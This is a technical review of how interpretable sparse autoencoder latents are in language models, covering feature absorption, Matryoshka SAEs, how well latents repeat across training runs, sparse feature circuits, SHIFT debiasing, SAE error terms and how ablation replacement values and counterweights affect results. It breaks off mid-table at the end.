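Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and trace it to the sparsity penalty. Let $f_L$ and $f_{lion}$ be the model's directions for "starts with L" and for the word "lion", and assume they are perpendicular unit vectors. Leaving out everything else, the activation on "lemon" is $f_L$ and the activation on "lion" is $f_L + f_{lion}$. An SAE with one latent per concept activates one latent on "lemon" and two on "lion". But "lion" always starts with L, so the L latent adds no information there. If the direction of the "lion" latent includes the L component, the SAE can turn the L latent off on "lion" and reconstruct the same activation with one latent.

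A number $\delta$, from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption, describes the range of solutions in their proof:

$$w_L = f_L - \delta f_{lion}, \qquad d_L = f_L, \qquad w_{lion} = f_{lion}, \qquad d_{lion} = f_{lion} + \delta f_L$$

On "lion", the encoder gives the L latent an activation of $1-\delta$ and the "lion" latent an activation of 1. The decoder then returns

$$(1-\delta) f_L + (f_{lion} + \delta f_L) = f_L + f_{lion}$$

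The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, while the sum of the activations, $2-\delta$, falls as $\delta$ rises. $\delta$ makes no difference on "lemon". So more absorption always lowers the training loss, provided that "lion" occurs in the data.

The proof leaves out the decoder lengths in Templeton and colleagues' penalty. With them included, the penalty on "lion" is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls continuously from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. Weighting by decoder length therefore reduces the benefit of absorption but doesn't prevent it.

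To test whether training finds the family of solutions covered by their proof, Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on synthetic data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when the features occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution, and the reconstruction error would not have revealed the difference.

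Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied from input to input, its latent had an activation of 1.00 when the feature occurred alone and 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. At a strength of 0.75, the latent turned off completely. Absorption can also happen when the specific feature sometimes occurs without the general one. When it did so in 5% of cases, the general latent still dropped to 0.67 whenever both were present.

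### Ablating a latent that is already off

On a fully absorbed word, the general latent's activation is already zero, so ablating it while keeping the error term can't change the output. The result would be the same whether or not the model used the word's first letter.

The next table shows what several edits do to the strength of the L component, which starts at 1 for both words.

| Edit | "lemon" | "lion" |
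|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate the L latent | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate the "lion" latent | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 |
| Steer by adding $2f_L$ | 3 | 3 |
| Project out $f_L$ | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher labels the L latent from its top examples, steers with it and finds that the model answers "L" more often. The researcher then ablates it on "lion" to test the natural-mechanism claim, and the output doesn't change. The model does use the first letter of "lion" to spell it, though the researcher could reasonably conclude otherwise from this result. The ablation has no effect because the latent is already inactive on "lion", so there is nothing to remove. Backup components can also hide an ablation's effect, but they do so by compensating for something it removed.

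Other tests fail for the same reason. Che and Li's swap of natural values would have no effect between "lion" and "tiger", because the L latent is zero on both. The L latent's attribution score for ablation is also zero on "lion", no matter how much the model depends on $f_L$.

Ablating the "lion" latent damages the spelling, but a researcher who trusted its label might wrongly conclude from this that the model recalls the animal in order to spell the word. The edit in the last row of the table is the most informative because it removes the letter feature $f_L$ and leaves $f_{lion}$ in place. To make that edit, a researcher has to know $f_L$ from a source other than the dictionary.

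Ablating the L latent does nothing on the words it misses, but if it misses only a few, its average effect over hundreds of words will still look right. Chanin and colleagues worry about this for latents that track bias or deceptive behaviour, because users need to be confident that the latent catches every case.

### Counting absorbed words

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues took the words whose first letter the probe recognised but on which all the main latents for that letter were silent. They ran the ablation test on up to 200 of these words per letter. A word counted as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect was at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's. The absorption rate is then

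$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, including ones they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. A later replication with Gemma Scope at layer 12, *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (Dvořák, 2026), measured a rate of 1.0% at an $L_0$ of 445 and 12.7% at an $L_0$ of 22.

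A letter latent can also fail to fire without being absorbed. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also finds more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. But in its ReLU SAEs with an $L_0$ below about 50, the letter latents fired on only 9–70% of the words with their letter, and no other latent absorbed the rest. Those SAEs had no latent for the letter. The missing information may be in the error term, which edits to latents don't change.

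The ablation test stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt. The test also misses partial absorption and cases in which several latents share the letter, so Chanin and colleagues consider their absorption rate an underestimate.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, replaced ablation with a calculation that works at any layer. It measures how much of the probe direction $p$ each latent contributes. On words where the main latents supply less than the model's activation contains, the score is

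$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_{abs}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in S_{abs}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in S_{main}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

where $S_{main}$ contains the main latents, $S_{abs}$ the absorbing ones, and each $d_i$ has length 1. In the case of partial absorption above, the main latent supplied 0.22 of a component of 1.00. If the other latent supplied the remaining 0.78, the score is 0.78. The ablation test would have counted zero, because the main latent was not completely off.

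The new score is also much more permissive. Karvonen and colleagues' published settings place no minimum on a latent's similarity to the probe and no limit on the number of absorbing latents. Any active latent outside the main set counts if its contribution is positive, however small. Directions in a large dictionary overlap somewhat even without absorption, so part of the score could reflect that overlap.

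In a blog post, Dvořák argues that the projection method over-reports absorption on tasks other than spelling. Dvořák tested both methods on whether a word is capitalised. A version of the projection method that required one latent to dominate the others flagged 12% of 130 cases, compared with 3% for random directions. The ablation method flagged none of 727 candidate words on Gemma-2-2B and none of 273 on Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B did the task with 91% accuracy, and at the same layer the ablation method did detect absorption in spelling.

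The disagreement seems real, but it doesn't show which method is wrong. The ablation test requires one latent to have a much larger effect than any other, so it would also return zero if several latents shared the information about capitals. Dvořák thinks this sharing is plausible and claims only that the projection method reports more than the ablation method on this one property, in one family of models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited most of SAEBench but left out the absorption score because it diagnoses one particular fault rather than measuring general quality. It is still unclear whether the score is valid outside spelling.

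The word "absorption" itself adds to the confusion. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for nearly the opposite outcome, in which one shared latent for "fruit" replaces the latents for apple, banana and pear. Suppose $k$ of these are present at once, each with a component of its own of length $\alpha$, and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate latents cost $\lambda k$ and reconstruct the activation perfectly. The shared latent costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper when

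$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

When only one fruit is present, using the shared latent never lowers the penalty. The directions of the separate latents in this calculation already include the shared component, so Chanin and colleagues would say that these latents have absorbed it.

### Matryoshka SAEs and what they cost

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues developed, try to remove the incentive for absorption. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how they work. Training orders the latents and picks a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$. The SAE has to reconstruct the activation using only its first $m_1$ latents, then its first $m_2$, and so on, and the loss adds up all the errors:

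$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert h - \hat{h}_{m_i} \rVert_2^2$$

Suppose the smallest group contains the L latent but not the "lion" latent. On "lion", this group can't reconstruct $f_{lion}$, which gives a squared error of 1. If the L latent doesn't fire, $f_L$ is missing too and the error rises to 2. The L latent now has to fire on "lion", because the group has no "lion" latent to reconstruct $f_L$ instead.

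The Matryoshka design reduces absorption reasonably well. When Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B, it had the least absorption at the usual levels of sparsity. Absorption also worsened only slightly for this design as the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while it worsened more for every other design.

The main drawback of Matryoshka SAEs is that, at the same sparsity, they reconstruct activations less accurately than the TopK and BatchTopK designs, which limit the number of active latents directly. More of the activation then ends up in the error term, which makes completeness claims harder to support. Training also takes more computation because of the repeated reconstructions. With more than about 200 latents active per token, Matryoshka SAEs often lose their advantage on the other tests.

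Part of the broader case for Matryoshka SAEs has also weakened. Karvonen and colleagues ranked them first on two tests that ablate latents and measure the damage to separate classifiers. Chanin found both tests unreliable. At one common setting, the scores on both fell as an SAE was trained longer, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. The absorption results don't depend on these tests.

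Latents can also turn off for reasons other than absorption. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the latents active on a noun in prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the noun's latents should remain active. Typically, 20–60% of them turned off, and more turned off as adjectives were added. Matryoshka SAEs showed the same general trend, though they should have behaved differently if absorption were the main cause.

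Some of the lost latents, about 60% in the middle layers, had been active on the same word earlier in the model and may already have had their effect. Most of these had values close to zero at the noun before the encoder applied its cutoff, so they had faded and were not strongly suppressed. A researcher who shows that a latent matters for "shovel" should still check that it is active on "yellow shovel" before extending the claim to that phrase.

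### Training the dictionary again

Absorption means a latent's role depends on which other latents the SAE has learned. This raises the question of whether another training run would produce the same latents.

Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, questioned whether latents are basic units. They trained one SAE on the decoder directions of another and, as Martin-Linares and Ling summarise the results, found that one latent can often be approximated by a sparse mixture of simpler "meta-latents". Chanin and colleagues cite an example from related work in which a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Ablating the Einstein latent would remove all of these together, so a researcher couldn't tell from the result alone which one the model was using.

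Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested repeatability by training SAEs on the same data from different random starting points. They found that only about 30% of latents recurred between runs on Llama-3-8B, as reported by Delisle and Tan (2026) in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In seven of the ten models they studied, Delisle and Tan found that the latents that matter most to the model were the least repeatable.

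They trained several SAEs per model, usually five, and ranked the latents by how much ablating each one increased the model's prediction error. A latent counted as matched if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one in another run. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run. Among 50 latents drawn at random, only 19 to 27 would have had no match.

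The cause is a single direction that dominates the activations. A few coordinates take enormous values at a few token positions, so 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lies along one direction, the first principal component. A TopK SAE can reconstruct this component in many ways. For example, if the component contributes (2, 0), one latent pointing along it could supply this, or two latents could contribute (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose second coordinates cancel. Each training run produces a different set of partly aligned latents.

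Ablating one of these latents breaks the cancellation. Removing (1, −1) leaves an activation of (1, 1), whose second coordinate is no longer zero. Keeping the error term doesn't prevent this, because subtracting the latent from the original activation leaves the same imbalance. Delisle and Tan ablated only the parts of the top 50 latents that lie outside the dominant direction. This reproduced 88–100% of the average damage in the four models they tested, so the latents looked important mainly because removing one left the others unbalanced.

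Their remedy is to subtract the dominant component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, researchers can instead exclude latents partly aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking. This removed less than 4% of latents and brought that share to 77.5–96%. On GPT-2, the average effect of ablating a top-50 latent on prediction error then fell from 0.097 to 0.013, so most of the apparent importance had come from the excluded latents.

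The problem was much smaller in the two Gemma models, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance. Their top 50 latents already recurred at rates of 87% and 92%. The size of the problem also depends on the type of ablation. On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan replaced each active latent's value with another nonzero value from that latent's distribution, rather than with zero, and 83% of the top 50 recurred without any correction. With the same change on Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% recurred.

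SAEs with an ordinary ReLU and a penalty on activation size avoided the problem in every model, and 95–100% of their top 50 latents recurred across runs. In the two-latent example, each latent has a length of 1.41, so building (2, 0) from both gives a penalty of 2.83, compared with 2 for a single aligned latent. The penalty therefore favours one solution that every run can find. However, ReLU SAEs had the worst absorption in Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, so even when an SAE's most important latents are repeatable, there can still be gaps in what they respond to.

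Even after the correction, only 44–68% of all latents recurred. Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee repeatable latents either, and Martin-Linares and Ling tried to select for them. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents over seven cycles, each time keeping the latents that contributed most to the model's predictions. A core of 197 latents survived the last two selections. Because surviving latents kept their encoder directions from one cycle to the next, their survival shows that they remained useful, but not that a fresh run would find them again.

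### Numbered latents, directions and groups

The claim that latent 6510 is the "starts with S" latent is about one dictionary for one layer. If another training run has no such latent, the effect claim still holds, because researchers can still add the latent's decoder direction to Gemma's activations. The natural-mechanism claim becomes more doubtful. The model computes the same thing whichever SAE the researchers train, so a latent that appears in only one run is a poor candidate for a part of the model's own computation.

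Directions that recur across runs are better candidates. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from the top 50 and patched them to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. To count as a success, the model also had to keep its answer when only another noun changed. With the original ranking, the success rate was 0% on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded the partly aligned latents, it rose to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%. These rates are low, but they changed by no more than half a percentage point when the latents were replaced with their matches from other runs, so the effect depended on the directions rather than on their index in a particular dictionary.

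Groups of latents may be more stable than individual latents. According to Delisle and Tan, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that many individual latents do not recur, but the subspaces they span largely do. This would explain why the dictionaries vary, since two SAEs can divide the same few dimensions differently and still describe the same part of the activation.

Testing a claim about a group of latents by ablation requires a complete list of the group's members. Karvonen and colleagues point out that steering a few important latents can change behaviour even when many others carry the same concept, whereas setting latents to zero removes the concept only if the researcher has found them all. For "starts with L", the list would include the letter latent and every word-specific latent that has absorbed the letter. Most of these are inactive on any one prompt, so tests on a handful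 of words would miss them. Removing the probe direction doesn't require a list, but the model doesn't always use a direction that a probe can read.

Zhang and colleagues tested groups in Pythia-160M, using families of nouns from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into categories. Adding a family's direction at layer 6 raised the model's score for the category relative to alternatives, and reversing the direction lowered it. Random directions had less effect. But adding the direction of a family member instead had the same median effect. The result therefore doesn't justify attributing the effect to a "fruit" latent rather than an "apple" latent, and Zhang and colleagues claim it only for the subspace the family shares. Since they added directions to the model's activations, the result shows that the shared subspace is sufficient to raise the category's score. Testing whether the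 model relies on that subspace for ordinary text would require removing the shared component while leaving each word's own component in place.

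## Removing latents from a circuit, and the part the dictionary misses

To find out what a model relies on for ordinary text, researchers can ablate a few latents and see whether a behaviour breaks, or ablate everything else and see whether it survives. Marks, Rager and colleagues did both in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025, first posted in 2024). They searched for circuits made of SAE latents and included the SAE's error terms as possible members, so they could measure how much of a behaviour depends on interpretable latents and how much on what the dictionary misses.

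### Scoring latents and error terms

Their main task was subject-verb agreement, in which the model should continue "The teacher" with "is" and "The teachers" with "are". They used four sentence types, including some with another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like".

They studied Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, using separate SAEs for three parts of each layer. One SAE covers the output of the attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Another covers the output of the MLP, which processes each token position separately. The third covers the residual stream, the running total to which every attention head and MLP adds its output.

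Each latent at each token position is a node in the model's computation, and so is each error term. Marks and colleagues score a node $a$ by its indirect effect, which is the change in the output when the node takes its value $a'$ from a second sentence:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(x \mid a \leftarrow a') - m(x)$$

For example, suppose $x$ is "The teacher", the second sentence is "The teachers", and $m$ is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If $m$ is −3 on "The teacher" and rises to −1 when we set one latent to its value on "The teachers", that latent has an indirect effect of 2.

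They estimate these effects with integrated gradients, using ten points between the two values. A single gradient was accurate for most nodes but underestimated the effects in the earliest layers. They then average each node's effect over all sentence pairs and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value.

Averaging favours latents with small effects on every sentence over latents with large effects on a few. In the 2024 version, Marks and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 for one circuit. A latent with an effect of 2 on 4% of the sentences would average 0.08 and be excluded. A latent with an effect of +1 on half the sentences and −1 on the other half would average 0 and also be excluded.

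With a high threshold, the circuits are small enough to read by hand. For sentences with a relative clause between the subject and the verb, the circuit had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others promote the matching verb forms. A second pathway includes latents that respond to the boundaries of the clause and move the subject's number past it. Both circuits contain error nodes. Marks and colleagues could not interpret these nodes directly, so they labelled them by position or by the latents around them.

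### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its average over the task's sentences. If $m(C)$ is the resulting average score, $m(M)$ the full model's score and $m(\emptyset)$ the score with every node at its average, then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Suppose the full model scores 5, the fully ablated model scores 1 and the circuit alone scores 1.84. The faithfulness is (1.84 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.21. Both hand-read agreement circuits had this faithfulness, so they recover about a fifth of the performance that full ablation removes on those sentences.

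Larger circuits recovered more of the models' performance. Averaged over the four sentence types, about 100 nodes were enough for most of Pythia's performance and about 500 for most of Gemma's. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to recover half. But this comparison favours the SAEs, because an error node counts as one node even though it is a whole vector with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The scores also leave out the first third of each circuit, because nodes there respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words from the ones Marks and colleagues used to find the circuits.

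Completeness is measured by ablating the circuit and calculating the faithfulness of the rest of the model, which should be 0 if the circuit is complete. Ablating a few nodes eliminated the models' performance, even with all the error terms left in place, so the errors could not perform the task without the latents. With neurons, this took hundreds of ablations in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

A completeness claim needs a high faithfulness score for the circuit as well as a low score for the rest of the model. Suppose three components pass the subject's number along a chain, and the circuit contains only the middle one. Ablating it breaks the chain, so the rest of the model scores 0, which is a perfect completeness score. But the middle component can't do the task alone either, so the circuit's faithfulness is also 0.

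Marks and colleagues also calculated faithfulness with the error nodes removed. The circuits lost some performance without the errors of the attention and MLP SAEs. Removing the residual stream's errors severely disrupted both models, and no circuit could reach the full score, however many latents it contained. The difference makes sense because an MLP's output is only one addition to the residual stream, which contains everything that earlier layers have computed. Small losses can also accumulate. If removing the errors preserved 95% of the relevant signal at each of Gemma's 26 layers, only 26% would remain at the end.

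### Making a classifier ignore gender

Marks and colleagues then used circuits to change what a model relies on. In their method, SHIFT, a person examines the latents in a classifier's circuit and ablates those that seem irrelevant to the task.

The classifier predicted from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it could succeed by detecting gender. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On this data, the predictions of a classifier that used only profession would match gender (professor for men, nurse for women) 50% of the time.

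The circuits contained 67 latents in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. Marks and colleagues read the texts that activated each latent and the words it promoted, judged 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents irrelevant, and set those to zero. They could then retrain the final classification step on the same biased data. The table gives accuracies in percent. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

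| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
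| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The concept bottleneck is a classifier whose only input is the similarity between the model's representation and each vector in a list of concept vectors. In the two rows that mention balanced labels, an automatic procedure picked the latents or neurons with the largest effect on gender, using labels that SHIFT doesn't need.

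SHIFT removed about 89% of the Pythia classifier's above-chance accuracy on gender and about 95% of Gemma's. It also made the Gemma classifier worse at identifying professions, but retraining fixed this. The retrained classifiers' predictions still matched gender only about half the time, although gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data. Any gender information the ablations left must have been harder for the classifiers to use than the information about profession.

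These results provide better evidence about natural mechanisms than steering usually does, because the edits turn off latents that were active on ordinary biographies. However, the random control is weak because most latents in a large dictionary are inactive on any given biography, so ablating them does nothing. A better control would ablate random latents that are active on the biographies.

The claim about the concept is less secure, because the latents might represent particular words rather than gender. The blog post *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* repeated the Pythia experiment but ablated only the ten of the 55 latents that came from the embedding, the model's first representation of each token, before it uses any context. Profession accuracy was 85.6% and worst-group accuracy was 72.3%, close to the results of ablating all 55. Ablating only the other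 latents gave 84% and 58.5%.

The post also reports the results of deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies. A new classifier that read layer 1 reached 93.7%, with 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. At layer 4, which SHIFT used, deleting the words gave only 86.5%.

A reply to the post accepted its main point but suggested that SHIFT may work here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, in which case it might fail wherever word deletion fails. The reply also noted that SHIFT has an advantage, since reading a circuit can reveal an unwanted signal nobody had suspected, whereas a researcher has to know about the signal before deleting words. Biographies that reveal gender without gendered words, for example by mentioning a women's college, could be used to test whether the latents represent gender more generally.

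### What the error term contains

An SAE's error may look harmless if it accounts for little of the activation's variance. In the 2024 version of their paper, Marks and colleagues put this share at 1–15% for their Pythia SAEs, but for the Gemma-2-2B SAEs in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the share rose from 6% at the first layer to 53% at layer 22. Marks and colleagues also noticed that better SAEs left less of the effect in the error nodes.

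The direction of the reconstruction error matters as well as its size. Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in GPT-2 with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activations. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predicted next-token probabilities about two to four and a half times as much as the random points did.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that two follow-up studies replaced the random direction with the difference between two randomly chosen activations, and Gurnee's gap disappeared. A random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions probably affects little that later layers use. SAE errors therefore don't seem unusually harmful, but they disturb the model about as much as an equally large step towards another real activation, which is still a reason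 not to treat them as noise.

Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error could be predicted from the activation itself. They fitted a matrix $B$ that splits the error into two parts:

$$e = Bh + r$$

The part $Bh$ is the linear error, and the remainder $r$ is the nonlinear error. They fitted $B$ on 150,000 activations from Gemma and Llama models and tested it on 97,000 others. Depending on the SAE, the linear error explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector. The error's size was easier to predict. In most layers, a linear probe explained 70–95% of its variance.

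Researchers can predict an SAE's error without understanding it. Suppose an activation has three coordinates and the SAE has no latents for the third. The error is then $(0, 0, h_3)$, which a matrix can predict perfectly by copying the third coordinate. The fit shows that the SAE is missing a whole direction, but not what that direction represents.

Engels and colleagues think the linear error contains more features that a larger SAE could still learn. When they trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear errors separately, the SAE for the nonlinear error reconstructed its input less accurately and had less interpretable latents. In the middle layers they examined, the nonlinear error also stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents stayed about the same. If that trend continues, larger dictionaries alone won't eliminate the nonlinear error.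 Both kinds of error increased the model's prediction error in proportion to their size.

Error terms make it hard to calculate how much of a behaviour a set of latents accounts for. Suppose a circuit reaches a faithfulness of 0.9 with its error terms and 0.4 without them. A researcher could report 0.9, but the error terms have no interpretation, so 0.4 is the safer figure for a claim about the latents alone.

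The errors don't necessarily contain half of the information about the subject's number, since they might contain other information that later layers need in order to use the latents. Patching an error term between "The teacher" and "The teachers" can distinguish these cases, because the two differ only in number. Some error nodes in Marks and colleagues' circuits passed this test, so some of the information about number seems to lie outside the dictionary.

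A third option is to hold every error at its value from the unedited run, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does. But when SAEs cover many layers, the fixed errors in later layers still contain information from that run. For example, some of the information that an ablation removes in layer 5 may come back through the error in layer 6, making the layer 5 latents seem less necessary than they are.

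### Zero, the mean or another input's value

Marks and colleagues replaced nodes with their average values when measuring faithfulness, but with zero in SHIFT. An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose a component has a value of 10 on plural sentences and 8 on singular ones, and the model's preference for "are" over "is" equals that value minus 9. The table shows the effect of each replacement on a plural sentence.

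| Replacement | New value | Preference for "are" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −9 | −10 |
| Mean over all sentences | 9 | 0 | −1 |
| Mean over plural sentences | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Value from the matching singular sentence | 8 | −1 | −2 |
| Value from a random sentence | 10 or 8 | 1 or −1 | 0 or −2 |

Zero ablation removes the whole component, including the large part that is the same on every sentence. Mean ablation replaces the component's value with its mean over all sentences, which removes only what distinguishes singular from plural. Resample ablation uses the value from another sentence, which shows what happens when the component carries the wrong information. If that sentence is chosen at random, half the replacements change nothing, because both sentences are singular or both are plural.

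The choice of replacement value may matter less for a sparse latent than for an attention head, whose output is hardly ever zero. If a "plural subject" latent has a value of 4 on plural sentences and 0 on singular ones, zero ablation sets it to the value it has on the matching singular sentence. Zero is therefore a reasonable choice in SHIFT.

In a 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a researcher asked which attention head in layer 12 drives a latent that fires on repeated words. The prompts had the form A, B, a short gap, then A again, and the model had to predict B. The table shows how much the latent's activation changed when the researcher ablated each head.

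| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |

Head 3 appears to drive the latent under zero ablation, but under mean ablation head 2 has the largest effect, and removing it makes the latent more active. The researcher nearly published the zero-ablation result as a circuit before trying mean ablation.

The mean-ablation result doesn't rule out head 3, though. The researcher averaged each head's output over the same repeated-word prompts. If head 3's repeat signal is about equally strong on all of them, the average still contains it, and substituting the average changes little, just as the mean over plural sentences changed nothing in the invented example. A better test would take the replacement from matched prompts without a repeat. In the same experiment, ablating head 6 reduced a different latent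 by about 30% with both methods, which is stronger evidence of a connection.

The choice between zero and mean ablation seems to matter less for whole circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared the accuracy lost under each, taking the means from inputs with altered answers. The two losses had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and MLPs, and 0.86 or 0.80 for neuron circuits, depending on how the researchers chose the neurons. These correlations are across many circuits, so the two methods could still disagree for one head and one latent.

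### Opposition that looks like self-repair

Researchers usually use the term self-repair when later components seem to take over part of an ablated component's work, as if the damage had switched something on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose a simpler explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Some later components already oppose the ablated one in the unedited model, and they oppose it less when its signal weakens.

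They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict on each. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then changed these core neurons by measured amounts. If a neuron has the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, replacing its value with $v$ gives a dose of

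$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it midway between its values on the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value. In the invented verb example, $m$ is 9 and $\Delta$ is −2 on the plural sentence, so mean ablation over all sentences is a dose of 0 and zero ablation is a dose of −9. For a pair with values of 9.5 and 8.5, zero ablation is a dose of −18. A researcher who sets a component to zero on every prompt therefore applies a different dose to each pair, usually without knowing it.

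Ahmad and colleagues measured how much later components contributed to the verdict at each dose. Within the natural range, from −1 to 1, the contribution of component $r$ was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is called a counterweight. Suppose the core contributes $4\lambda$ to the score and a counterweight later in the model contributes $-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the dose. Without an edit, $\lambda = 1$ and the score is 4 − 1 = 3. At $\lambda = 0$, both contributions vanish and the score is 0. Removing the core's signal therefore lowers the score by 3 points, although the core contributed 4. A researcher might conclude that the counterweight repaired a quarter of the damage, when it had only stopped subtracting the point that it subtracted before the edit.

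Intermediate doses can distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on only when the signal is gone. At a dose of 0.5, the counterweight should contribute −0.5, while the backup should still contribute nothing. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested the half doses. The lines predicted the new results with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

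The evidence is narrower than their claim that self-repair has a single explanation. Most of it comes from one task, and in the four larger models they selected later components that promote or suppress words related to truth. They studied neurons, attention heads and directions calculated from the weights, but no SAE latents. Almost any smooth response looks straight over a short enough range, and they acknowledge that other smooth curves could fit. Still, the half doses are good evidence against a sudden switch in the components they tested.

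Counterweights can also hide a component's contribution completely. If the later component in the example contributed $-4\lambda$, the total would be 0 at every dose, and ablating the core would leave the score unchanged. To measure the core's contribution, the researcher could hold the later component at its unedited value of −4 during the ablation. The score would then fall from 0 to −4.

An ablation with no effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a latent. An offsetting effect, a duplicate or a fixed error term can hide the loss, or the latent may already have been off on that input because of absorption. The replacement value may also contain the same information as the original. If the ablation lowers the right answer's score but leaves it the highest, accuracy won't change.

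### Different latents for the same task

A set of latents can also seem unimportant because the model uses other latents on each prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which first appeared in May 2026, tested this on Gemma-2-2B with six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers took the top 10% of the latents that had received a score as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, contained the latents that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They measured consistency as the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

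$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they compared the accuracy lost from ablating each task's own circuit with the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. The table gives the averages for three kinds of circuit, with the specificity gap as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| Circuit made of | Reuse | Specificity gap |
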